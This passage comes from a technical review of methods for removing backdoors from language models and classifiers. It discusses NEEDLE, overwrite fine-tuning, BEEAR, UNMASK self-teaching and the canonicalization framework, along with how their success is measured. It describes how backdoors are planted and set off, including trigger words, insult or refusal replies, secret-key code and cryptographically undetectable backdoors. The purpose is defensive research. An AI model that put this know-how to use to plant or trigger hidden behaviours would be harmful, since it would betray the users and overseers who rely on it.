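Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also found that exact matching can miss refusals. They trained teacher models to refuse with a fixed sentence when they saw a trigger, then used the teachers to train student models that never saw a backdoor example. Every student had an ASR of 0.0% when only exact matches of the fixed sentence counted. But an AI judge that looked for refusals in any wording found that one student, a version of Gemma-4B, refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, compared with about 4% of the same prompts without the trigger.

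Ignoring capitals and punctuation in the search made no difference, and searching for "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and flagged some replies that weren't refusals. On the teachers, which repeat the sentence almost word for word, the judge and exact matching gave results within one percentage point of each other. The judge matched human labels on 49 of 50 replies.

An attack success rate measured by a judge needs a baseline, because a model may comply with some harmful requests even without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. According to a judge, the model complied with 89% of triggered prompts and 18% of the same prompts without the trigger. The 18% was the model's ordinary behaviour, so a perfect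 clean-up would leave an attack success rate of about 18%.

Even an accurate test for refusals measures only whether the model avoids the attacker's target. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* counts any refusal without a valid reason as a successful attack, which would have caught the "We are sorry" replies. But it tests instruction following only on prompts without the trigger, so a model that answered every triggered prompt with nonsense could pass both tests.

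### Scoring the answers themselves

Some recent work does score answers to triggered inputs. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) plants a backdoor in the component that finds documents for a language model, and measures F1, an accuracy score, with and without the trigger. Before clean-up, F1 was 53.99% on clean questions and 25.62% on triggered ones. A large gap remained after fine-tuning on clean data, even with pruning first.

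That experiment also tested whether planting a second backdoor and then removing it would remove the original too. The second disappeared completely, but the original survived. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports much better results from a similar idea in chat models, with large drops in ASR for three unknown backdoors. Either the different systems or the different measures, F1 in the first experiment and ASR in the second, could explain the disagreement.

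Open-ended writing needs a different reference. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares a defended model's stories and dialogue with those of a clean model by overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, and has people rate coherence from 1 to 5. Overlap is a weak test because two good endings to a story may share few words. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compares the model's probabilities for the next word instead of judging the text.

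Text classifiers are easier to score because every input has a correct label. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) add the trigger to every test input, including those already in the target class, and measure how often the model gives the original label. They compare the result with that of a model retrained only on clean data. Their method trains the model to respond the same way with and without the trigger.

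In one test, Llama-2 was trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker's target was "positive", and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure.

| Method | Negative reviews labelled positive | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | 5.96% | 66.89% |
| Chapagain's method | 19.96% | 79.35% |
| Retraining on clean data | not reported | 78.99% |

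Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to avoid the attacker's replies, scores much better on the first measure and much worse on the second. If half the reviews are positive, the model gets about 94% of the triggered negative reviews right but only about 40% of the positive ones, because the trigger now pushes it towards answering "negative". In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this trigger shifting and report it in models trained to raise the loss on poisoned examples.

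R-Acc would also miss the problem, because it leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. The size of the effect is uncertain, since accuracy after negative preference optimisation had a standard deviation of almost 14 points across the three training runs.

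## Language models: answering as though the trigger were absent

Training a model away from the attacker's reply can leave the trigger pushing towards a different wrong one, as it did with the film reviews. A stricter aim is for the trigger to make no difference at all. Kim, Lampos and Drayson set this aim for chat models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, where NEEDLE is the name of their method. With $\theta$ for the backdoored weights, $\theta'$ for the cleaned ones and $\tau(x)$ for prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, they want

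$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

The condition on the left is the label-recovery goal, with the backdoored model's reply to the untriggered prompt as the reference. The condition on the right requires ordinary prompts to get the same replies as before cleaning.

### A defender who already knows the trigger

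Kim's team assumes that the defender has the weights but not the poisoned data, and knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. The defender can therefore add the trigger to any prompt and see how the model responds. In the tests, the trigger is either the invented word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt or a sentence such as "Current year: 2024" at the start. The team says the method's main limitation is that someone must find the trigger first.

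Someone who knows the trigger that precisely could also delete it from incoming prompts. The backdoored model would then receive $x$ instead of $\tau(x)$ and give exactly the reply the goal requires. Such a filter would have to be deployed with every copy of the model, and it would miss a variant of the trigger that still works. But Kim's team compares NEEDLE only with other ways of changing the model, so the results don't show how much the weight edit gains over a filter.

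### Taking one direction out of the weights

A chat model passes an internal state, a long list of numbers, from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. NEEDLE looks for the direction in which the trigger moves that state and stops the layers from adding anything along it. The steps are:

1. Take 100 harmless prompts with and without the trigger, and average the model's state over the words of its replies. This gives two averages per layer, $\mu^t$ with the trigger and $\mu^o$ without it.
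2. Subtract $\mu^o$ from $\mu^t$, drop the part of the result that is parallel to $\mu^o$, and scale what remains to length 1. This is the backdoor direction $b$.
3. Do something similar with 100 refusals and 100 compliant replies to harmful prompts. The difference between their averages gives one refusal direction, and the variation among the pairs gives three more. These four form the columns of a matrix $R$, and the space they span is the refusal subspace.
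4. Go through layers 12 to 34 in order, and edit each matrix $W$ that writes to the state:

$$W^{*} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

5. After each edit, run the model again, measure how far its state has drifted along the refusal directions, and fit a small correction that restores it without adding anything along $b$.

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal subspace. The edited matrix writes nothing along $b$ because $b^\top u=\|u\|^2$, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because $R^\top u=0$. Step 5 is necessary because each edit changes the input to later layers.

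A backdoor that makes the model refuse needs a different step 1. Only the triggered replies would be refusals, so the difference would mostly reflect refusal. Kim's team instead appends the same ordinary reply to the prompt with and without the trigger, so that only the trigger differs.

### Why removing the backdoor weakened refusals

The backdoor direction overlaps with the refusal directions, so deleting all of it also deletes some of what makes the model refuse. For example, in a two-dimensional state, let the refusal direction be $(1,0)$ and the backdoor direction $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and suppose a layer adds $(1,1)$ to the state.

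Subtracting everything along $b$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.16,\,-0.12)$. This removes the backdoor part, but also 84% of the layer's contribution to refusing. NEEDLE's edit instead gives $(1,\,-0.75)$, which also has no component along $b$ but keeps the refusal part at 1.

Kim's team measured the effect on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model they had trained to reply "You are stupid!" when the trigger appeared. Before cleaning, the model gave harmful replies to 47.5% of 749 harmful prompts.

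| Edit | ASR | Change in harmful replies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | +14.0 |
| Also protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | +11.6 |
| Also protect four, with the correction (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | +5.8 |

Protecting a single refusal direction helps little because most of the backdoor direction's overlap with the refusal space lies in the other three. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two is 0.11 with one refusal direction and 0.40 with four. The extra directions do affect refusals. Removing all four at one layer cut Gemma's refusal rate on prompts it usually refused from 95.3% to 18.0%, while equally large changes in random directions left it between 56% and 81%.

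This protection requires a larger edit. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between $b$ and the refusal subspace, NEEDLE has to change a layer's output by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as much as plain removal would. For backdoors that insert a line of code, $c$ is below 0.2 and the factor is about 1.02. For the refusal backdoor on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, $c$ is 0.86 and the factor is almost 2. If the backdoor direction lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and no edit could meet both requirements.

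### Results against six backdoors

The attacker's reply in these tests is an insult, a refusal or a line of code containing a secret key, and each is paired with both triggers. The table shows averages over the resulting six backdoors in each model. Overwrite fine-tuning, which also requires knowing the trigger, trains the model to answer triggered prompts normally.

| Model | Defence | ASR | Capability lost | Change in harmful replies (points) | KL divergence |
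|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | None | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |

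Capability is the average score on five public tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The table shows capability loss relative to the backdoored model, so a negative number is a gain.

NEEDLE's lead over overwrite fine-tuning in ASR comes entirely from one type of attack:

| Attacker's reply | ASR after NEEDLE | ASR after overwrite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.5% to 3.0% | 0% to 1.0% |
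| Refusal | 0% to 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code with a secret key | 0% | 84.0% to 91.5% |

The comparison on code is unequal. This backdoor responds to the trigger only when the prompt asks for code. Kim's team gave NEEDLE coding prompts, but trained the overwriting baseline on the same 100 general instructions for every attack. The backdoored model would have answered most of those normally even with the trigger, so there was little to overwrite. Training the baseline on coding prompts would have been fairer.

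NEEDLE does worst on the refusal backdoor, as expected from the geometry. Overwriting almost eliminates that backdoor but damages the model's ordinary refusals. On Qwen with the year trigger, harmful replies rose from 1.2% to 18.7% after overwriting and to 2.9% after NEEDLE.

Qwen's average change of −3.74 points is also misleading, because all of the improvement comes from one insult backdoor. In that test, harmful replies to ordinary prompts fell from 57.0% to 28.5% after the edit. In the other five tests, they rose by 1.2 points on average. The fall in the insult test is good for safety, but it breaks the condition that the model should answer ordinary prompts as it did before.

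### The KL figures cover ordinary prompts

The KL divergence figures in the main results compare the two models only on prompts without the trigger, so they don't measure what happens when the trigger is present. KL divergence seems ideal for measuring whether the goal has been met, since the goal compares distributions.

An appendix adds triggered prompts, with a different problem. Kim's team has the backdoored model reply to each one, usually with the attack, and measures how far the cleaned model's word-by-word predictions are from the backdoored model's. A successful defence should produce a large distance.

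| Measurement | Prompt for the backdoored model | Prompt for the cleaned model | Score of an untouched backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | $x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| Appendix | $\tau(x)$ | $\tau(x)$ | 0 |
| The stated goal | $x$ | $\tau(x)$ | Large |

A defender who did nothing would get a perfect score on both measurements. In the appendix, overwrite fine-tuning scores about 0.05 against the code backdoor on Gemma, though the resulting model still inserted the secret key in at least 84% of replies. NEEDLE scores about 0.76. The paper warns that a low value here doesn't mean better removal.

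The measurement that matches the goal would take the backdoored model's reply $y$ to the ordinary prompt and compare, at each word $i$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<i})\ \|\ p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid \tau(x),\,y_{<i})\bigr)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before word $i$. It needs no extra data, because the team already has the prompts, the trigger and both models.

The evidence for recovery is therefore indirect. Kim's team plotted the state of Gemma with the refusal backdoor, and after NEEDLE the points for triggered and untriggered prompts lay in the same place. For the insult backdoor, the trigger had moved the state by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction at layer 30. The edit reversed that shift, but some of the trigger's effect on the refusal directions remained. These plots show only the directions NEEDLE was designed to control, and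 changes elsewhere could still make a reply poor. ASR isn't direct evidence of recovery either, because it is measured by searching for particular words and so has the weaknesses of exact matching.

For the insult and refusal backdoors, the ordinary-prompt KL uses harmless instructions, so it can also miss changes in how the model responds to harmful ones. It was only 0.16 on the Qwen model whose harmful replies fell by 28 points.

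### Four kinds of answer to train toward

Other defences also replace the attacker's reply with a particular answer, but they choose different answers and need different knowledge:

| Method | What the defender needs to know | Intended reply to a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | The trigger | The backdoored model's reply without the trigger |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | The trigger, or part of the attacker's reply | The reply that came with the prompt in a clean dataset |
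| BEEAR | What counts as an unsafe reply | A safe reply, for harmful prompts |
| Self-teaching | The trigger, which a detector supplies | The backdoored model's predictions without the trigger |

#### A clean response from a dataset

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, introduced overwrite fine-tuning. (This is a third Li, unconnected to anti-backdoor learning or activation correction.) They insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give the reply $y$ from a clean dataset:

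$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta\bigl(y\mid\tau(x)\bigr)$$

They explain why they don't simply train the model away from the attacker's reply. An attacker may put a bad phrase $r$ in front of an otherwise good answer $y$, and the probability of the whole reply then splits into two parts:

$$\log p(r,y\mid\tau(x)) = \log p(r\mid\tau(x)) + \log p(y\mid\tau(x),r)$$

Lowering the total also lowers the probability of the good answer. Overwriting raises the probability of $y$ as the immediate reply, which displaces $r$.

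The team used two datasets to plant a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B that made the models answer "Current year 2023" with "You are stupid". Ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate between 94.88% and 99.92%, while overwriting reduced it to 0.02% or less. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, changed by less than one percentage point.

The method can work without knowing the trigger if the defender has seen the attacker's reply. The defender searches for artificial input vectors that make the model produce that reply, which Li and colleagues call a parrot prompt, and then overwrites the parrot prompt instead of the trigger. With the full reply, the attack success rate was at most 0.34% and MMLU accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points. With only the reply's first token, the attack success rate was at most 0.13% and accuracy fell by up to 4.5 points.

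These tests measure whether the insult disappears and how well the model answers exam questions without the trigger. They don't score the quality of its answers to triggered prompts, although the loss trains the model to give good ones. The model also didn't write the dataset's reply, so training it to imitate that reply changes how it writes in general. This probably explains part of the KL divergence of 0.50 to 0.55 that Kim's team measured on ordinary prompts.

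#### A safe response under a simulated trigger

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, deal with a defender who doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's reply or even whether there is a backdoor. (Yi Zeng also led the work on I-BAU, and the two methods have the same structure.) They noticed that very different triggers all shift a model's internal state in a fairly uniform direction. BEEAR therefore searches for a shift $\delta$ instead of a string of words. With $y_h$ for an unsafe reply to a harmful prompt $x$, $y_s$ for a safe one and $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output when $\delta$ is added at layer 9, the search solves

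$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_{h,i}\bigr) - L\bigl(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_{s,i}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

and training then changes the weights to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_{s,i}\bigr) + \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\bigl(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j\bigr)$$

The second sum covers $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good replies $y'_j$, so that the model stays useful. In most experiments, the unsafe reply is the single word "Sure", because a model that starts with it usually goes on to comply.

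Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. ASR, as measured by an AI judge, was between 76% and 95% before cleaning and between 0% and 7.5% afterwards. For two of these models, the team also used a separate model to score replies, with higher scores meaning safer replies. In one, cleaning raised the average score with the trigger from −12.83 to 2.71, compared with 2.79 without the trigger, so replies were then about equally safe with or without it.

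Before cleaning, the eighth model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks when the trigger was present. After cleaning, it did so on none, though with so few tasks the true rate could still be as high as 16%. The test also checks only for security flaws, so secure code that didn't work would pass.

BEEAR's stated goal is for the model to behave the same with and without the trigger. But its training applies the shift $\delta$ only to harmful prompts, and no term in the loss covers how the model answers harmless prompts when the shift is present. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if the attacker wants something the defender hasn't thought of as unsafe, such as a link to a particular website.

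#### The model's own untriggered answer

The training loss in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* has much the same goal as NEEDLE's. The method, UNMASK, first looks for the trigger by hiding each word of a prompt in turn. It flags a word if hiding it changes the predicted answer a lot and the word is unlikely given the rest of the prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this caught 99.3% of triggered prompts.

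UNMASK then makes two copies of the backdoored model. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, with weights $\theta^T$, and the other is the student, with weights $\theta^S$. The teacher sees only the prompt without the trigger. The student sees both versions and learns to match the teacher on each:

$$\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_j(x;\theta^T)\,\|\,p_j(\tau(x);\theta^S)\bigr) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_j(x;\theta^T)\,\|\,p_j(x;\theta^S)\bigr)$$

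Here $p_j$ is the predicted distribution for word $j$ of the answer before the model has filled in any words. These models predict all the positions at once, so the comparison takes a single step. The defender needs no written replies, and the experiments used only 512 unlabelled prompts.

The sum on the left is almost the measurement missing from the NEEDLE results. It also restrains every wrong answer at once, which a loss against one target can't do. Chapagain and colleagues explain why with Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence between two distributions is at most $\epsilon$, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the trigger could raise the probability of any particular label by at most 10 percentage points, whichever label the attacker wanted. (Their own method has no frozen teacher. It uses labelled clean data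 instead to keep the model's answers correct.)

Averaged over twelve groups of backdoored models, self-teaching lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 1%. An AI judge's score for answers to clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. The results don't include a score for answers to triggered prompts, even though the loss targets those answers.

### One harmless prompt and one harmful prompt

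Whether a model's untriggered answer is also a safe response depends on the prompt and the model. A list of bakery names is safe, but when the request is for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, the untriggered answer is safe only if the model would normally refuse.

| Prompt | Backdoored model without the trigger | Safe response | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery names | Suggests some names | Suggesting names or declining would both be safe | Not necessarily |
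| Fraudulent email, and the model normally refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Fraudulent email, and the model normally complies | Writes the email | Refuses | No |

If a cleaned model refused the bakery prompt whenever the trigger appeared, it would harm nobody, but it would be useless to the person asking. If the attacker had planted a refusal backdoor, refusing would be what the attacker wanted. Safety alone is therefore too weak a goal for harmless prompts, and evaluators of methods like BEEAR should count refusals on harmless prompts that contain the trigger.

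On a harmful prompt, giving a safe reply and answering as though the trigger were absent are the same goal as long as the model refuses without the trigger. BEEAR relies on this. For the seven models whose backdoor made them comply with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues got the safe replies by running 400 harmful prompts through the backdoored model without the trigger. These models complied with at most 3.3% of harmful prompts when the trigger was absent, so nearly all of the replies were refusals.

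### When the teacher itself misbehaves

That shortcut would have failed on the models with an insult backdoor in the NEEDLE experiments. Without the trigger, the two Gemma versions gave harmful replies to 47.5% and 64.3% of harmful prompts. A defender who copied their untriggered answers would have taught the cleaned model to give harmful replies when the trigger was present.

NEEDLE and self-teaching have this weakness because both use the backdoored model as the standard for good behaviour. The attacker may have weakened its safety training on purpose, or the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor may have done so by accident. The Gemma models with a refusal backdoor gave far fewer harmful replies, at 6.8% and 4.4%, and their training data, unlike the insult data, included hundreds of refusals of harmful requests. Whether the damage was deliberate or accidental, a perfect match to the teacher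 preserves it. A second backdoor with another trigger would also survive, since the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal it.

A teacher can also look safer than it is. Kim's team found that the standard training data for the refusal backdoor made models give the attacker's refusal to harmful prompts even without the trigger. Part of the apparent safety came from the backdoor, so removing it properly would have made the model look less safe. The team added training examples to separate the model's safety from the backdoor before taking any measurements.

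In masked diffusion models, a student doesn't necessarily copy all of its teacher's harmful behavior. One teacher, the LLaDA-8B model backdoored to comply with harmful requests, complied with 18 of 100 harmful prompts even without the trigger. After self-teaching, its student complied with only 5 of the same 100 prompts when the trigger was present.

That is safer than the goal required, but it's still a mismatch, because the student refused at least 13 triggered prompts that the teacher would have answered. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the student saw little of how its teacher handled harmful requests. A mismatch of this kind won't necessarily favour refusal.

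A defender could use the untriggered answer as the standard for harmless prompts and a refusal for harmful ones. BEEAR's two sets of prompts come close to this, but the defender would also need to add the simulated trigger to the harmless prompts. They would then have to decide which prompts are harmful, and labeling harmless prompts as harmful would teach the model to refuse reasonable requests that contain the trigger.

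## Formal definitions of a secure clean-up

A defender who trains a model to match its own untriggered answers also preserves anything else the attacker changed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a goal called canonicalization, which requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not the model the defender received had a backdoor. This goal doesn't use the suspect model as its reference.

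Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings. Auditors examine the filings the model flags as fraudulent, and the authority approves the rest unread. The supplier, a company called Eve, delivers a model that is right about 90% of filings. Eve could have hidden a list of favoured people whose filings always pass, and another of people who nearly always get audited. Eve could also sell tax evasion by making a tiny change to a fraudulent filing, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", so that the model approves it. Only Eve has the secret key needed to find a change that works.

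The authority may be unable to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser et al. showed in 2022 that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The 2024 paper therefore proposes ways to remove backdoors without looking for them.

### Canonicalization

Let $D$ be the distribution of real inputs with their correct labels, and let the loss $L_D(f)$ be the share of inputs that a model $f$ gets wrong. Many models have a loss below some small $\varepsilon_0$. In this framework, a backdoor is a malicious choice among them. The definition doesn't involve triggers or target labels, so it covers Eve's secret lists as well as the altered addresses.

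The defender first settles on a canonical distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D$ of models that they would be happy to receive, such as the models that an honest training run could produce. This distribution may depend on $D$ but not on the model that the supplier delivers. A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the delivered model $f$ and draw fresh samples from $D$. If $\mathcal{G}_f$ is the distribution of its output, the mitigator is secure when every $f$ with loss at most $\varepsilon_0$ satisfies

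$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\mathcal{G}_f,\ \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D\bigr)\le\mu(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{g\sim\mathcal{G}_f}\bigl[L_D(g)\le\varepsilon_1\bigr]\ge 1-\mu(s)$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The defender can make $\mu(s)$ as small as they like by raising the security parameter $s$, but this requires more computation.

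The condition on the left is the security requirement, and the one on the right is the accuracy requirement. Both are needed, because a mitigator could meet the first by always returning the same useless model, or the second by returning Eve's model unchanged. Training a new model from scratch would satisfy both, so a mitigator is only worth having if it uses far fewer resources.

The defender can check that $f$ has a low loss by testing it on roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled samples, and needs no other assumption about $f$. The defender must also assume that $D$ belongs to a family for which the mitigator works, and that Eve has no control over $D$.

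A global mitigator produces a whole cleaned model. A local mitigator takes one input $x^*$ and produces only the answer that the cleaned model would give, which can take far less computation. When the answers are numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a looser, loss-based version of security, which requires the mitigator's answer to be within $\delta$ of the canonical answer, except with probability $\mu(s)$.

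### A wrong answer that the attacker did not influence

Target avoidance and label recovery both specify which answers are acceptable on a triggered input. Canonicalization instead limits how much the answer can depend on the model the attacker supplied. It therefore allows a cleaned model to give a wrong answer, even the attacker's target label, as long as it would have been just as likely to give that answer if the supplier had been honest.

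Let $f_1$ be an honest model and $f_2$ a backdoored one, both with low loss. The cleaned versions are each within $\mu(s)$ of the canonical distribution, so the probability of any event can differ between them by at most $2\mu(s)$. Suppose a cleaned model reads 82% of stickered stop signs correctly if it started as an honest network and 10% if it started as a backdoored one. The attack success rate might be zero in both cases, but the chance of a wrong answer differs by 72 percentage points, so the clean-up method isn't secure. Under this definition, a clean-up therefore fails if it merely turns a targeted backdoor into an untargeted one that causes arbitrary wrong outputs.

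If the defender takes honest training as canonical, the standard is roughly the answer a never-poisoned model would give to the same triggered input. The defender doesn't need that model, because the proof of security replaces a direct comparison with it.

Canonicalization leaves the canonical model's own mistakes in place. If an honest model misjudges one filing in ten, a cheat can search for a filing that it gets wrong. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents evidence that all trained networks contain internal directions that an attacker can exploit without planting anything, and canonicalization towards honest training would not remove them. The definition doesn't guarantee that the canonical model reads stickered stop signs correctly, so a car that meets it could still fail to stop at one.

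It does deal with a subtler backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping the distribution of a network's weights close to that of honest training. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that shortens it. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ first and then draws the matrix so that it sends $z$ almost to zero. Adding $z$ to any input then barely changes the output, even though the two inputs are very different. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find such a vector in a reasonable time.

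A network like this has almost the same distribution as an honest one, but its trainer knows a secret about its particular matrix. Canonicalization blocks this because it must hold for every fixed $f$. The randomness in the cleaned model comes from the defender's random choices and samples, which $z$ does not help predict.

### Correcting a program that adds wrongly

The mitigators build on a technique from the 1980s for getting reliable answers out of an unreliable program. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ (it keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user can proceed as follows:

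1. Pick a random number $u$ between 0 and $n-1$.
2. Ask $P$ for $x+u$ and for $y-u$.
3. Ask $P$ to add the two results. The $u$ cancels, so the answer should be $x+y$.
4. Repeat with new values of $u$ and take the majority answer.

As a formula, one round is

$$C(x,+,y)=P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr)$$

For example, let $n=100$, and suppose $P$ always gets $27+45$ wrong. With $u=80$, the calls are $27+80=7$, $45-80=65$ and $7+65=72$, which is the right answer. The user queries the faulty entry only when $u$ is 0 or 45.

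Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so at least one of the three is wrong at most 45% of the time. All three are therefore right in at least 55% of rounds, and with enough rounds the right answer wins the majority vote without the user having to find out which inputs $P$ gets wrong. At exactly 55%, a vote over 1,001 rounds would go wrong about 0.07% of the time.

The example works only if the errors are scattered at random, and an attacker would avoid that. Someone who corrupted every addition starting with 27 would spoil only 1% of additions when $n=100$, but the call for $27+u$ would fail in every round. The clean-up is safe against an attacker only if each query, taken on its own, looks like a random input whatever $x^*$ the attacker chooses.

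Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, describe a method that has this property. Suppose the correct labels follow a linear function $f$ on lists of numbers modulo a large prime. The defender picks a random list $b$, asks the model for its answers at $x^*+b$ and $x^*+2b$, and uses

$$f(x^*) = 2f(x^*+b)-f(x^*+2b)$$

Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, both answers are right at least two thirds of the time, wherever the attacker put the errors. To get the same guarantee for a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender needs $d+1$ points on the line and a model that is wrong on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs.

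Randomized smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, also combines a model's answers to several altered inputs. But unlike the queries at $x^*+b$ and $x^*+2b$, which can be anywhere in the input space, its queries are slightly noisy copies of the input, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the model's answers near $x^*$.

### Labels that are nearly linear

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary numbers. Suppose a model estimates unpaid tax from $n$ figures in a filing, and the correct amount is close to a linear function $h$ of those figures. Their theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, one with no dents or holes.

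The model's accuracy is unknown outside the region, and without modular arithmetic a query such as $x^*-u$ may fall there. The defender instead queries two points on a line with $x^*$, chosen so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region.

Picking points evenly along the line would not achieve this. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 centred at $x^*$. Half of the line from the centre to the surface lies within distance $1/2$ of the centre, but that inner part of the ball holds only $2^{-n}$ of its volume. The correct probability density at distance $r$ is $n r^{n-1}$, so with 100 figures per filing ($n = 100$), half of all draws are more than 0.993 from the centre.

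The defender fits a straight line to the model's answers at the two points, extends it back to $x^*$ and reads off the value. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers. Because both points are usually far from $x^*$ and only about $1/n$ apart, a small error in either answer tilts the line a lot. If the model is within $\delta/20n$ of the correct label on nearly all inputs, the result satisfies

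$$\Pr\bigl[\,|y^*-g^{\text{ideal}}_D(x^*)|>\delta\,\bigr]\le\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } x^*$$

where $y^*$ is the mitigator's answer. The method needs no labelled samples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to $n$. Since the canonical function here is $h$ itself, the method also comes close to recovering the correct label.

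Eve can still choose where $y^*$ falls within the error margin. If the authority audits anyone whose estimate is over a threshold, Eve can decide the outcome of cases within $\delta$ of it. An improved mitigator uses labelled samples to measure how far Eve's model tilts the line, and subtracts the effect. The average of its answers then equals the canonical answer, though Eve can still affect how widely they vary. This version assumes that the noise in the correct labels is benign.

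Random rounding also limits Eve's influence. The defender adds a random offset to the answer and rounds down to a multiple of $\beta\delta$, so two answers less than $\delta$ apart usually become the same number. With $\beta=10$, the probability of any particular result differs by at most about 10 percentage points from its probability under the canonical answer, but the error margin grows from $\delta$ to $11\delta$.

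For polynomials of degree $d$, the error can grow by a factor of around $(nd^2)^d$. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender has only the model to query and insists on the correct label. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a pair of functions on the unit ball, which for $d=2$ are

$$h_0(x)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_1(x)=1-\|x\|^2$$

In 10,000 dimensions, the two functions differ by more than 0.01 on at most a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the ball, but by 1 at the centre. A defender who queries a model that outputs 0 everywhere can't tell which function is correct, so they can't promise the right answer at the centre. Canonicalization would allow the defender to answer 0 there even if the correct answer were 1, as long as they gave the same answer for every accurate model Eve might have supplied.

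### Cleaning a whole model

The paper's global mitigator handles inputs made of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, again evenly distributed. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. The mitigator works if the correct labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights are all at least $\tau$ in size. Shallow decision trees are an example. The steps are:

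1. Query Eve's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity that has a large weight.
2. Throw away the weights and estimate them again from fresh labelled samples.

Eve's model can influence the result only through the list of parities. If the model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$, each of its weights is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding weight in the true function. Parities that belong on the list therefore have weights of at least $2\tau/3$ in Eve's model, and the others have at most $\tau/3$. Every model that meets the accuracy requirement leads to the same list, so this mitigator achieves the strict total-variation version of security.

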